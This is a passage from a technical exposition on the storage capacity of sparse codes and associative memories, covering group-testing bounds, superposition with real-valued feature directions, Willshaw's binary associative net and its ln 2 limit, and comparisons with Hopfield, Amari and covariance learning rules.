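Known constructions need on the order of s² log m units, which is within a factor of about log s of the bound. For typical sets, Inan, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) state in *On the Optimality of the Kautz-Singleton Construction in Probabilistic Group Testing* that on the order of s log m units are necessary and sufficient if the chance of error only has to approach zero. In the worst case, even a more elaborate reader would not avoid the s² growth in units. Aldridge and colleagues cite a theorem of Chen and Hwang that any code separable for 2s features becomes s-disjunct once at most one unit is added, so separable codes need almost as many units as disjunct ones.

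### Real-valued directions

The active units of a top-k layer also have values, which the OR discards. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove comparable results for layers in which each feature has a direction, a list of n real numbers, instead of a set of units. They write d for the number of units and n for the number of features, which are n and m here. Let x be a list of m zeros and ones that marks the features present, and let W be the n × m matrix whose columns are the directions. The layer holds Wx, the sum of the directions of the features present, and the readout is

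$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and b is a list of m offsets. Recovery succeeds if the readout is positive for exactly the features that are present.

If the directions have length 1, a feature that is present adds 1 to its own readout. Every other feature present adds interference equal to the inner product of its direction and the direction of the feature being read. The offset sets the threshold between present and absent features.

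Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 25 units and 50 features, whose directions form an equiangular tight frame. The inner products between different directions all have the same size, here 1/7, and differ only in sign. This is the smallest size possible for these numbers of units and features. With s features present, the readout of an absent feature can be as high as s/7, and that of a present one as low as 1 − (s − 1)/7. A threshold fits between these extremes only if 2s − 1 is less than 7, so the layer can read every set of up to three features. It can often read larger sets too, because positive and negative interference partly cancels. Ivanitskiy and colleagues plot a set of six for which the readout works.

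When m is much larger than n, the inner products in an equiangular tight frame are about 1/√n, and the same reasoning guarantees recovery for every set of up to about √n/2 features. For random Gaussian directions, the guarantee is slightly weaker, of order √(n/log m). Recovery works for much larger sets if they are typical. The offset can remove the average interference from s random features, and if the directions are evenly spread and no two are too similar, the interference varies around that average by only about √(s/n). This variation must stay below 1/2 for all m features at once, which happens with high probability when s is well below n/log m. As with binary codes, n must grow roughly as s² to guarantee recovery of every set, but only as s log m to recover typical ones.

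Binary codes are a special case of this model. If we scale each code to length 1, the inner product of two codes is their overlap divided by w. This is never negative, so interference can raise a readout but not lower it. A threshold therefore exists for every set of s features if st/w < 1, which is the same condition as w > st.

However, with real values, the s² growth depends on how the features are read. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to read back every combination. A method that searches for a sparse set of features to explain the layer's values can succeed with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

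None of these real-valued results limits how many units can be nonzero. In the model of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a single feature can make all n units nonzero, and a top-k layer would set all but k of them to zero before any readout. For s simultaneously active features to keep their directions intact, each direction can have only about k/s nonzero entries, as in the binary case.

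## Willshaw's associative net

The packing bounds and false-alarm rates depend only on the patterns. An associative memory has a further limit because it stores all its patterns in the same connections. Willshaw and colleagues calculated this limit in 1969 for a net whose connections are either on or off.

Willshaw and his colleagues started from the hologram, which some researchers had proposed as a model of memory, and looked for a simpler device with the same advantages. In their first design, light passed through two cards with pinhole patterns and made spots on a third. They recorded the pair of patterns by punching a hole in the third card at every spot. When light was sent back through the third card and one of the patterns, the brightest spots reproduced the other pattern. Many pairs of holes led to the same spot, so the device could also recognise a pattern that had shifted sideways.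 Francis Crick pointed out that this property would be awkward to build from neurons. They gave it up in their next design, the associative net, which had a separate connection for every pair of units.

### Storage and recall

The net is a grid in which n input lines cross n output lines, with a connection at every crossing. All connections are initially off. Storing an input pattern with its output pattern switches on every connection between an active input line and an active output line. Connections that are already on stay on, and the net keeps no record of how many pairs have used them.

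At recall, the threshold is the number of active units in the cue, so an output unit fires only if it has switched-on connections from all of them. Storing a pair switches on all these connections for the correct output units. With a perfect cue, the correct units therefore always fire, and the only possible error is that extra units fire too.

The 1969 paper, which Willshaw reprinted in his thesis, gives an example with eight input units, eight output units and four pairs of patterns.

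| Active input units | Active output units |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 |

Each pair needs nine connections, which makes 36 in total. Four of them occur in two pairs, such as the connection from input 1 to output 4, so 32 of the 64 connections end up on:

| Input unit | Output units to which its connection is on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
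| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 5 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 7 | 3, 4, 8 |
| 8 | 1, 5, 7 |

For the cue 2, 5, 8, the threshold is three. Only output units 1, 5 and 7 appear in all three of the cue's rows, and they form the correct pattern. The cues 2, 4, 6 and 1, 3, 7 also recall the correct patterns. But the cue 1, 2, 3 produces 3, 4, 6, 7, in which unit 3 is wrong. Storing the fourth pair had switched on the connections to output 3 from inputs 1 and 3, and storing the third pair had switched on the one from input 2. Winners-take-all recall would not remove this error, because all four units have a count of three.

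### Why the limit is ln 2

Accidents of this kind become more common as the net fills up. Suppose it stores M random pairs, each with k active units on both sides. One pair switches on a given connection with probability k²/n². The connection is still off after M pairs with probability (1 − k²/n²)^M, which is close to exp(−Mk²/n²). The fraction of connections that are on is therefore

$$p = 1 - e^{-Mk^2/n^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M = \frac{n^2}{k^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

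A wrong output unit fires if its connections from all k active units of the cue are on, which has probability $p^k$. There are almost n such units, so each recall produces about $np^k$ wrong ones. Willshaw and colleagues took the net to be full when this number reaches one:

$$np^k = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{\log_2 n}{\log_2 (1/p)}.$$

It remains to choose p. Each recalled pattern supplies about k log₂ n bits, since each of its k active units could be any of n. The M patterns together supply Mk log₂ n bits, and there are n² connections. Substituting for M and then for k gives

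$$\frac{Mk\log_2 n}{n^2} = \frac{\log_2 n}{k}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-p} = \frac{\ln p\,\ln(1-p)}{\ln 2}$$

bits per connection. This is largest when p = 1/2, so the net works best when half its connections are on. The result is

$$k = \log_2 n, \qquad M = (\ln 2)\,\frac{n^2}{k^2},$$

with a limit of ln 2, or about 0.69 bits per connection. An ordinary computer memory can hold one bit in each binary element, so the associative net comes within about 30% of it.

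The product ln p ln(1 − p) also determined the best code weight for reading several features at once, and the reason is the same. The connections of one output unit record the union of all the input patterns stored with that unit active. Recall then applies the all-units-on test, since the unit fires if the cue lies entirely inside this union. Each output unit thus works as a Bloom filter for its own input patterns, and it is most efficient when half full. The number of patterns that half-fill it is its load:

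$$\frac{Mk}{n} = \frac{n}{k}\,\ln 2.$$

If each output unit belonged to only one pair, only k of its n connections would be on. A net that makes full use of its connections therefore has a high unit load.

### Nets of finite size

For n = 1024, the optimum is k = 10, and the net holds about 7,270 pairs, about seven times the number of output units. Each unit is active in about 71 patterns. If patterns could not share units, the net could hold only 102.

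This net stores about 0.54 bits per connection, rather than 0.69. The higher figure comes from using k log₂ n, or 100 bits, as the information in each pattern. That is an overestimate because the order of the ten units does not matter. The correct value is $\log_2 \binom{1024}{10}$, or 78 bits, which gives a capacity of 7,270 × 78 / 1024² ≈ 0.54 bits per connection.

Willshaw also deducted the information needed to identify the one wrong unit in each recalled pattern. His results for nets that are half full approach the limit slowly:

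| Units (n) | Active units (k) | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.51 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 32,768 | 15 | 0.56 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 0.58 |

Nets of these sizes store more with slightly fewer active units. Sacouto and Wichert (2023), in *Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory*, give the optimum as log₂ n − 2, or eight for n = 1024. With eight active units and one wrong unit per recall, the net holds about 8,950 pairs, or 0.55 bits per connection before deducting errors. Only 42% of its connections are on, and the mean load is still about 70 pairs per unit.

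The criterion of one wrong unit is also a choice. Willshaw found that a net yields more information in total if it stores more patterns and recalls each less accurately. With about seven active units in each cue instead of ten, the net of 1,024 units can store 50% more pairs. Each recall then returns about as many wrong units as right ones, but the total information rises to about 0.64 bits per connection.

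To test the theory, Willshaw simulated the pinhole device instead of the net. The device obeys nearly the same equations but has n storage points instead of n² connections, so it holds only 1/n as many pairs and is easier to simulate at large n. In an earlier test with Longuet-Higgins, the device had 256 points and patterns of eight points each, for which the theory predicts a capacity of 2.8 pairs. It recalled two pairs perfectly. After they added a third, recalling all six patterns produced four wrong points in total, and recall broke down when they added more pairs. With 1,024 points, the information retrieved came close to 69% of the maximum but never exceeded that figure.

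### Patterns with too many active units

Patterns with many more than log₂ n active units fill the connections too quickly. In the large net described by Graham and Willshaw, each cue has 1,440 active units, while log₂ of the number of output units is less than 13. When the net holds its 5,122 pairs, about 99% of its connections are on, and it stores only 0.04 bits per connection.

Removing most of the connections lets each remaining one store more information. If each output unit connects to a random 1% of the input units, it receives signals from about 14 active units of a cue, which is close to the optimum. Graham and Willshaw calculate that the net then stores 0.53 bits per connection, provided that recall corrects each unit's count for the number of active inputs it receives. But the total number of pairs stored falls to 694.

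A net can still store more patterns than it has units when k is well above the optimum. Gritsenko and colleagues cite experiments in which a Willshaw net of 4,096 units stored up to 7,000 patterns and retrieved them from noisy cues. Each pattern had on the order of √n, or 64, active units. With exactly 64, each unit would be active in about 109 patterns on average.

### Uneven loads and overloading

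The estimate $p^k$ treats the connections of an output unit as independent, but they all depend on the unit's load, the number of stored patterns in which it is active. In the net with n = 1024 and k = 10, random patterns give a mean load of 71 with a standard deviation of about eight. A unit with a load of 80 fires wrongly in about one recall in 440, and a unit with a load of 62 in one in 2,600. The heavily loaded units raise the average number of errors about a quarter above the estimate. According to *Neural Associative Memory and the Willshaw–Palm Probability Distribution* (2008), mathematicians have proved this approximation to be good only for extremely sparse patterns, such as those whose number of active units grows as log n. The optimal patterns are of this kind.

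Errors increase quickly beyond the limit. If the net holds half its limit of 7,270 pairs, only about one recall in a hundred includes a wrong unit. If it holds twice the limit, each recall returns about 60 wrong units with the ten right ones. The errors affect all stored patterns, old and new. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, point out that the storage rule can only switch connections on, so a net that keeps learning eventually has all of them on and can recall nothing.

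Willshaw tried to prevent this by switching off a few random connections whenever the net stored a new pair, which keeps p constant. Old pairs then fade quickly, because a correct output unit fails to fire as soon as it loses one of its k connections. For a million units and p = 1/2, he calculated that recall of a pair would miss one correct unit on average after the net had stored about 6.4 million others. The ordinary net holds about 1.7 billion pairs at the same p. Keeping only a tenth of the connections on raises the 6.4 million to about 86 million.

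### Noisy cues

Dubreuil and colleagues note that at maximum capacity, a recurrent Willshaw net, which feeds its output back as the next cue, can recall a pattern only from cues that are almost identical to it. A net must store fewer patterns to tolerate more errors in the cue.

Willshaw calculated how noisy cues affect a net with a million input and a million output units. He described each cue by two fractions. The first, g, is the fraction of the stored pattern's active units that are in the cue. The second, s, is the fraction of the cue's active units that belong to the pattern. (This s is unrelated to the number of features present.) If a pattern has 20 active units and the cue contains 16 of them plus four others, g and s are both 0.8.

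The threshold must now be 16 instead of 20, so that every correct output unit still fires. But a wrong unit now fires if any 16 of its 20 connections from the cue are on, so p has to be much lower than before. For each combination of g and s, Willshaw chose the pattern size and number of pairs that gave the most information per connection. The last column follows from his figures.

| g | s | Active units (k) | Pairs stored | Efficiency | Mean unit load |
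|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 17 | 2.0 × 10⁹ | 55% | 34,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 17 | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 32% | 20,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 20 | 7.0 × 10⁸ | 22% | 14,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 32 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 6% | 3,800 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 18 | 4.0 × 10⁸ | 11% | 7,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 31 | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 17% | 11,000 |

An efficiency of 55% means the net stores 0.55 bits per connection. With perfect cues, it can hold two billion pairs of 17-unit patterns. If patterns could not share units, it would be full after about 59,000 pairs. Half-wrong cues reduce the number of pairs it can hold by a factor of about 17, but each unit is still part of thousands of patterns.

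The best pattern size is the one that puts about 16 correct units in the cue, whatever fraction of the pattern the cue contains. When the cue contains only half of the pattern, the best size is therefore 31 or 32 active units.

Willshaw concluded from the last two rows that extra units in the cue do more harm than missing ones. The information stored is indeed lower when half the cue is wrong (11%) than when half the pattern is missing (17%), but the number of pairs stored is slightly higher. The patterns are larger in the case with missing units, so each one carries more information.

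These figures assume that the net can set its threshold to the number of correct units in the cue. Counting the cue's active units gives too high a threshold, because the count includes the wrong ones. Winners-take-all recall avoids this problem because it needs no preset threshold.

### Damaged connections

Damage to the net has a different effect from a cue with missing units, although Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins at first treated the two as equivalent. If four units are missing from a cue, every correct output unit receives exactly four fewer inputs, and the threshold can drop by four. If some connections fail, output units lose different numbers of inputs. The threshold then has to be low enough to include the correct units that lost the most inputs, but high enough to exclude incorrect units.

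Willshaw's calculations are again for nets with a million units on each side, and some of the switched-on connections fail at random. They allow up to one missing and one extra unit per recall. The bits per connection for the damaged nets come from his 1970 paper with Longuet-Higgins, and the loads are again calculated from the other columns.

| Switched-on connections that survive | Active units (k) | Pairs stored | Bits per connection | Mean unit load |
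|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | 2.0 × 10⁹ | 0.55 | 34,000 |
| 95% | 27 | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 0.23 | 15,000 |
| 90% | 31 | 3.7 × 10⁸ | 0.18 | 11,000 |
| 75% | 43 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 0.10 | 6,900 |
| 50% | 84 | 3.9 × 10⁷ | 0.04 | 3,300 |

Protecting the net against even 5% damage reduces the information it can store by more than half. At that level of protection, a correct output unit receives about 26 inputs on average, a wrong one receives about nine, and the threshold is 22. The larger patterns keep the counts for correct and wrong units separate.

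Each row describes a net designed for that amount of damage, with the pattern size and number of pairs chosen in advance to suit it. A net filled to its limit with patterns of 17 units would do much worse if 5% of its connections then failed. At the original threshold of 17, a correct output unit would fire only if all 17 of its connections survived, and the probability of that is about 42%.

### What the derivation assumes

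The calculation assumes that the patterns are random, independent and fixed in size, and that the net recalls them one at a time.

Fixed pattern size matters because the error rate depends strongly on the number of active units in the cue. In a half-full net of 1,024 units, a cue with ten active units produces about one wrong output unit, but one with five produces about 32. Willshaw calculated that if each unit is active independently with the same probability, so that pattern sizes vary, the limit falls from 0.69 to about 0.53 bits per connection. The best mean pattern size is then nearly twice log₂ n.

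Löwe and Vermet prove that the number of such patterns a Willshaw net can store still grows at the same rate, in proportion to n²/(log n)², with about log n active units in each pattern. As n grows, the probability that any particular pattern reproduces itself exactly tends to one. Their proof does not cover noisy cues or the stricter requirement that all the stored patterns reproduce themselves at once.

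If patterns use some units more often than others, part of the grid fills up while the rest remains empty. For example, if all patterns in the net with n = 1024 and k = 10 use the same 512 units on each side, they share a quarter of the connections, and these are half full after about 1,800 pairs instead of 7,270.

Sacouto and Wichert found that pixels in two standard image collections, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, are far from the ideal of rare and equal activity. To store such images, they trained an encoder made of groups of units, each of which responds to one part of the image. One unit wins in each group, and a penalty on units that win too often keeps their use even. The resulting codes worked nearly as well in a Willshaw net as random ones, and better than codes from autoencoders trained with a penalty for too much activity. The theory assumes that units are used evenly, but here the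 penalty on frequent winners produced that evenness, and other trained layers may not have it.

The last assumption, that the net recalls one pattern at a time, is the least realistic for a hidden layer with several features present. Suppose the full net of 1,024 units receives two cues of ten units at once. The threshold must stay at ten if all the correct output units are to fire. But a wrong unit now receives each of 20 inputs with probability 1/2, so it reaches the threshold 59% of the time. About 590 wrong units fire along with the 20 right ones. The net would have to hold fewer than 2,000 pairs to keep errors down to one per recall with two cues.

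## Palm's measure of capacity in bits, and other storage rules

Palm (1980), in *On associative memory*, measured capacity by how many bits a memory can give back. This is a better way to compare memories than counting patterns, because a pattern with many active units carries more information than one with few. He calculated that a matrix of 100 × 100 binary connections can hold more than 6,500 bits (0.65 per connection), and one of 1,000 × 1,000 more than 688,000 (0.69 per connection). In large memories the total grows in proportion to the number of connections.

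Palm's figure for 1,000 units is well above the 0.53 bits that Willshaw obtained for a half-full net of 1,024 units. Willshaw allowed only one wrong unit per recall, which keeps the total down. Willshaw's formula gives the greatest yield when each cue has a single active unit.

As an extreme case, suppose a net of 1,000 input and 1,000 output units stores 693,000 random pairs, each linking one input unit to one output unit. About half the connections are then on, so a cue turns on about 500 output units, of which only one is correct. Each recall narrows the answer from 1,000 units to 500, which is worth one bit. The 693,000 pairs therefore yield about 693,000 bits, or 0.69 per connection. Measured in bits, this memory is nearly perfect, yet it never identifies the correct unit. A capacity in bits therefore means little unless the required accuracy of each recall is also stated.

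### More patterns or more information

When accuracy is fixed at one wrong unit per recall, a net can store more patterns if they are sparser, but only up to a point. The table applies Willshaw's condition $np^k = 1$, where p is the fraction of connections that are on, to a net with 1,024 units on each side. Each pattern counts as $\log_2\binom{1024}{k}$ bits, with no deduction for the wrong unit.

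| Active units (k) | Pairs stored (M) | Bits per pattern | Bits per connection | Mean unit load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,300 | 19 | 0.15 | 16 |
| 4 | 12,700 | 35 | 0.43 | 50 |
| 8 | 8,900 | 65 | 0.55 | 70 |
| 16 | 4,300 | 116 | 0.47 | 67 |
| 32 | 1,700 | 202 | 0.32 | 52 |
| 64 | 580 | 341 | 0.19 | 36 |

Reducing the number of active units from eight to four lets the net store over 40% more pairs, but each pair carries little more than half as many bits, so the total number of bits stored falls. Reducing it from four to two lowers both the number of pairs and the bits per pair. A cue of two units tests only two connections per output unit, so 97% of the net's connections must stay off to avoid false matches.

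This last problem comes from the cue, not the output. In *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime*, Auer, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a related net that overwrites old pairs as it learns new ones. They counted how many new pairs it could learn before recall of an old one fell below a set quality. This number always rose as they made the output patterns sparser, but it rose and then fell as they made the input patterns sparser.

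The last two columns of the table rise and fall together. Each active unit in a pattern contributes roughly log₂ n bits, so the net stores about Mk log₂ n bits in n² connections. Since the mean load is Mk/n,

$$\text{bits per connection} \approx \text{mean unit load} \times \frac{\log_2 n}{n}.$$

For a net of a given size, storing as much information as possible therefore means giving each unit as many patterns as possible.

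The result also depends on which connections are counted. Knoblauch and Sommer consider a net that removes its unused connections after learning, as brains may do. The information per remaining connection can then exceed one bit and grow in proportion to log n. In the table, about 42% of the connections are on for k = 8 and 3% for k = 2. Counting only these connections gives 1.3 bits per connection for k = 8 and 4.8 for k = 2, which reverses their ranking.

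### Recall from part of a pattern

In autoassociation, part of the stored pattern serves as the cue, and the memory returns only the rest. Willshaw calculated what this costs. Let the cue contain a fraction β of the pattern's k active units. An output unit now has only βk connections to test, so the limit on errors becomes $np^{\beta k} = 1$. Each recall supplies about (1 − β)k log₂ n new bits. Substituting as in the case of pairs gives

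$$\beta(1-\beta)\,\frac{\ln p\,\ln(1-p)}{\ln 2}$$

bits per connection. The best choice is again p = 1/2, together with β = 1/2. The cue then has log₂ n active units, the whole pattern has twice as many, and the yield is (ln 2)/4, or 0.17 bits per connection.

This figure is the result of dividing by all n² connections in the grid. In autoassociation, the connection from unit 3 to unit 7 is on exactly when the one from 7 to 3 is on, so only about half the connections are independent. Dividing by those gives (ln 2)/2, or 0.35 bits. *Information storage capacity of incompletely connected associative memories* (1998) also reports that the maximum for autoassociation is half the maximum for pairs.

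For n = 1024, the best patterns for Willshaw's net have 20 active units, and the net stores about 1,820 of them. Any ten units of a pattern should retrieve the other ten, with about one wrong unit. Each recall yields 78 bits, for a total of about 142,000 bits, or 0.14 bits per connection in the grid and 0.27 per independent connection. The mean load is 36, half the load for pairs of ten-unit patterns.

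Willshaw attributed the loss to letting any part of the pattern serve as the cue. A pattern of 20 units has 184,756 different halves. If the same part of the layer always supplied the cue, only the connections from that part to the rest would be needed. Those connections, a quarter of the grid, would store 0.69 bits each, because the task would be heteroassociation again.

A third way of counting gives autoassociation the full 0.69 bits. Dubreuil and colleagues present the net with a complete stored pattern and check that the pattern stays the same when the net updates its units. They count all the information in the pattern and divide by n². This measures how many patterns can be stable states of the net, not how many it can restore from a damaged cue.

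### What counts as correct recall

Knoblauch, Palm and Sommer (2010), in *Memory Capacities for Synaptic and Structural Plasticity*, note that researchers have defined memory capacity in several ways. One family of definitions allows a fixed amount of output noise, which Knoblauch and Sommer define as the number of missing and extra units divided by the usual number of active units. One extra unit in a pattern with ten active units gives a noise level of 0.1. If the net feeds its output back as a new cue, recall can improve as long as the output is less noisy than the cue.

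A stricter criterion requires the net to recall any given pattern exactly, with a probability that approaches one as n grows. The expected number of wrong units, $np^k$, must then approach zero instead of equalling one. This takes slightly more than log₂ n active units per pattern, but the excess becomes negligible in very large nets, so Dubreuil and colleagues find the same limit of ln 2.

The strictest criterion requires the net to recall all M patterns exactly. The expected number of wrong units over all patterns is $Mnp^k$. Since M grows almost as fast as n², keeping this number below one at p = 1/2 requires about 3 log₂ n active units in each pattern. Patterns three times as large fill the connections nine times as fast, so the net holds a ninth as many. Each pattern carries three times as much information, so the total information falls to a third. The limit is (ln 2)/3, or 0.23 bits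 per connection, a result that Dubreuil and colleagues credit to Knoblauch and colleagues. The mean load also falls to a third.

The differences are large even in a small net. With 1,024 units and ten active, the limit of 7,270 pairs falls by half if 99% of recalls must be exact, and to about 2,400 if the expected number of wrong units across all recalls can be only one. The mean load falls from 71 to 35 and then to 23.

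Confusing these criteria can make a memory seem to store more than is possible. In the 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner developed a method for calculating the most patterns that a net could store with any setting of its connections. For binary connections and very sparse patterns of fixed size, the bound is about 0.45 bits per connection. Dubreuil and colleagues point out that Gardner's calculation requires all the patterns to be exact. By that standard the Willshaw net reaches 0.23, about half the bound, and its higher figure of 0.69 doesn't break the bound because it relies on a looser criterion.

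A memory that only has to recognise patterns can hold more than one that must recall them. Suppose the net accepts a pattern as familiar if all the connections among its active units are on. Gripon, Heusel and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories*, prove that, for patterns with about ln n active units, a random new pattern is almost certain to look familiar only when M exceeds

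$$2\ln\ln n \times \frac{n^2}{(\ln n)^2}.$$

Recall fails earlier than recognition, at a fixed multiple of n²/(ln n)², because one extra unit is enough to spoil a recall, whereas recognition produces a false match only if all of a pattern's connections are on by accident.

### Nets of realistic size

The limits above hold for infinitely large nets, and real nets approach them very slowly as they grow. Dubreuil and colleagues studied this approach in a net that can keep learning, using a rule proposed by Amit and Fusi. When the net stores a pattern, the rule switches on connections between active units with one probability and switches off connections between an active and an inactive unit with another. Old patterns fade as new ones arrive. The limit for this rule is 0.083 bits per connection, about an eighth of the Willshaw net's.

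In a net of 10,000 units, that limit corresponds to about 70,000 patterns. When Dubreuil and colleagues corrected for finite size, the capacity fell to 7,800 patterns, fewer than the number of units, with about 15 active units per pattern and a mean load of about 12. Simulations supported their method. Capacity here means the number of patterns the net can store before the oldest has only an even chance of exact recall.

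The corrections to the predicted capacity shrink in proportion to ln ln n / ln n, so making the net larger helps little. In one calculation, nets of 10,000 to a million units reach only 20% to 40% of the predicted capacity, and even a net of 10¹⁰⁰ units would fall noticeably short.

Much of the shortfall comes from patterns of unequal size. Fixing the number of active units roughly doubles the capacity of the 10,000-unit net. A k-of-n code fixes this number by definition, and so does a top-k layer if it always has exactly k active units. If sizes vary, subtracting from every unit's input an amount proportional to the number of active units in the cue raises the capacity from 7,800 to 12,000. Without this correction, the capacity rises to 10,400 if recalled patterns only need to be close to the stored ones.

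The standard formulas also become less accurate as patterns get larger, because their binomial approximation ignores the uneven loads of the units. In a net of 1,024 units filled until the predicted number of wrong units per recall, $np^k$, reaches 1, the actual number is about 1.25 for k = 10, about 3 for k = 32, and more than 7 for k = 64.

*Neural Associative Memory and the Willshaw–Palm Probability Distribution* mentions doubts about promising capacity results for patterns with more than log n active units, because those results relied on the approximation. In simulations by Dubreuil and colleagues, the approximation worked for k below about √n (100 for their net of 10,000 units) and failed above that. Top-k layers often use a k well above log n, so a capacity formula for very sparse patterns may overstate their capacity.

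### Sparseness or the storage rule?

Willshaw's net differs from most other associative memories in both its patterns and its storage rule. The best-known alternative, the Hopfield net, stores dense patterns, in which each unit is equally likely to be on or off. The connection between two units has a weight that goes up by one for each pattern in which the units agree and down by one for each in which they differ. A unit turns on if its weighted input is positive.

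Gripon and colleagues give its capacity as n/(2 ln n) patterns if a given pattern must be exactly stable, which is 74 patterns for n = 1024. By the same criterion, their formula gives about 10,000 patterns for the Willshaw net with about ln n active units (seven here).

The Willshaw net therefore holds about 135 times as many patterns as the Hopfield net, but each pattern carries only about 58 bits, compared with 1,024 in the Hopfield net. The information per connection is 0.55 bits for the Willshaw net and 0.07 bits for the Hopfield net, a ratio of less than eight. The mean loads are even closer, with each unit active in about 68 of the Willshaw net's patterns and 37 of the Hopfield net's.

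Swapping the patterns between the two rules can show whether the patterns or the rule makes the difference. With dense patterns, Willshaw's rule does much worse than Hopfield's. If 512 of 1,024 units are active, each stored pair switches on a quarter of the connections, and the net is full after about eight pairs.

Amari proposed a Hopfield-like net in which each connection counts the patterns that activate both its units, and a unit turns on if its input reaches a threshold. Gripon and colleagues prove that this net also stores on the order of n²/(ln n)² sparse patterns with about ln n active units each. A given pattern is stable if the number of stored patterns, M, is below 0.135n²/(ln n)², and unstable if M is above 0.46n²/(ln n)². The higher value is the exact limit for the Willshaw net with winners-take-all recall.

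At that limit, each connection has been used by 0.46 patterns on average, and just 8% of connections have been used by more than one. Willshaw's rule discards these counts, but it loses little because most are zero or one.

The block code of Gripon and Berrou reaches the same order of capacity when recall selects the strongest unit in each block. If a noisy cue activates several units in a block of their network, those units together add at most one vote to any unit in another block.

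These proofs also cover incomplete cues. If half the active units of a pattern are missing from the cue, the limit for the Willshaw net falls from 0.46 to 0.145 times n²/(ln n)². The number of patterns falls by two-thirds, but it still grows with n at the same rate. Gripon and colleagues assume that each unit is active independently, so the number of active units varies a little. They expect the same result for patterns with exactly k active units, but the dependence between units makes this difficult to prove.

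### How close simple rules come to the best possible

Amari's result shows that sparse patterns do not need Willshaw's rule, but it doesn't show how much a better rule could increase capacity. Feng and Brunel (2021), in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, compare simple rules with Gardner's bound across the range from dense to sparse patterns. They write f for the fraction of units active in a pattern, k/n.

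For dense patterns (f = 1/2) and connections of any strength, Gardner's bound is 2n patterns. The Hopfield net reaches about 0.14n, a fourteenth of the bound, if recalled patterns may contain some errors. A better rule for setting the connections could therefore store many more dense patterns.

For sparse patterns, Tsodyks and Feigelman proposed a covariance rule. Each pattern changes the connection between units i and j by

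$$(x_i - f)(x_j - f),$$

where x is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. With f = 0.01, the connection rises by 0.98 if both units are active and falls by 0.0099 if only one is. It rises by 0.0001 if neither is. The small reductions balance the large increases, so that on average random patterns leave the connection unchanged.

As f approaches zero, the covariance rule stores

$$M \approx \frac{n}{2f\ln(1/f)}$$

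patterns, and Gardner's bound approaches the same expression. No other rule, however elaborate, can then do appreciably better. Reducing each connection to its sign, so that it needs only one bit, lowers the capacity by a factor of just π/2, or 1.57. In Feng and Brunel's simulations with 4,000 units and f = 0.02, the loss was similar, about 1.5.

Both versions of the rule are again far from the limit at f = 0.01, where they reach only about a third of their respective bounds. A trained network could therefore still outperform a simple rule by a useful factor, but the gain would be much smaller than with dense patterns.

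At Gardner's bound, dense patterns give each unit a mean load of n, because each unit is active in half of 2n patterns. For very sparse patterns the mean load is Mf, or n/(2 ln(1/f)), which is smaller and falls slowly as f falls. Sparse codes store many more patterns because each pattern uses few units, even though each unit takes part in fewer patterns.

| Rule and patterns | Patterns stored | Mean unit load | Criterion |
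|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield, half the units active | n/(2 ln n) | n/(4 ln n) | A given pattern exact |
| Hopfield, half the units active | 0.14n | 0.07n | Some errors allowed |
| Willshaw, about ln n units active | 0.46 n²/(ln n)² | 0.46 n/ln n | A given pattern exact |
| Amari, about ln n units active | 0.135 to 0.46 times n²/(ln n)² | 0.135 to 0.46 times n/ln n | A given pattern exact |
| Covariance rule, f near zero | n/(2f ln(1/f)) | n/(2 ln(1/f)) | Some errors allowed |

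Under the same criterion, the number of patterns grows at very different rates in the Hopfield and Willshaw nets, but the load grows as n/ln n in both. A high load therefore arises when a memory has to store many unrelated patterns in connections between pairs of units, whether or not the code is sparse.

The table gives capacity per connection, regardless of how much each connection must store. A Willshaw connection needs one bit. Knoblauch (2024), in *Neural auto-association with optimal Bayesian learning*, studied a net that keeps a count for each unit and each pair of units. At recall, the net uses these counts to calculate the odds that each unit belongs to the pattern. Storing a count takes about log₂ M bits for M patterns, or 13 bits for 7,270 patterns, so a gain in bits per connection may disappear when capacity is measured per bit of storage.

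Knoblauch's rule is optimal for a single step of recall if the units in a pattern are independent, but Anders Lansner had noticed that an approximate version called BCPNN sometimes did better in autoassociation. Knoblauch ruled out a fault in his program. BCPNN did better only when the net fed its output back repeatedly, selected a fixed number of winners and stored patterns whose units were not strictly independent, such as those with a fixed number of active units.

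In a k-of-n pattern, each active unit makes it slightly less likely that any other is active, and even this weak dependence could reverse the ranking of the rules. After Knoblauch added a way to re-estimate the noise at each step, the Bayesian rule had the highest capacity overall. The features of a trained layer can depend on each other far more strongly, so the best rule for random patterns may not be best for them.

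### Connections among more than two units

All these nets store patterns in connections between pairs of units. Löwe and Vermet study versions of the Amari and Willshaw nets in which each connection joins r units, so the ordinary nets have r = 2. In the Willshaw version with r = 3, storing a pattern switches on the connection joining every three of its active units. At recall, each unit counts its switched-on connections to pairs of active units in the cue.

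For patterns with about ln n active units and a fixed r, they prove that the net can store on the order of

$$\frac{n^r}{(\ln n)^r}$$

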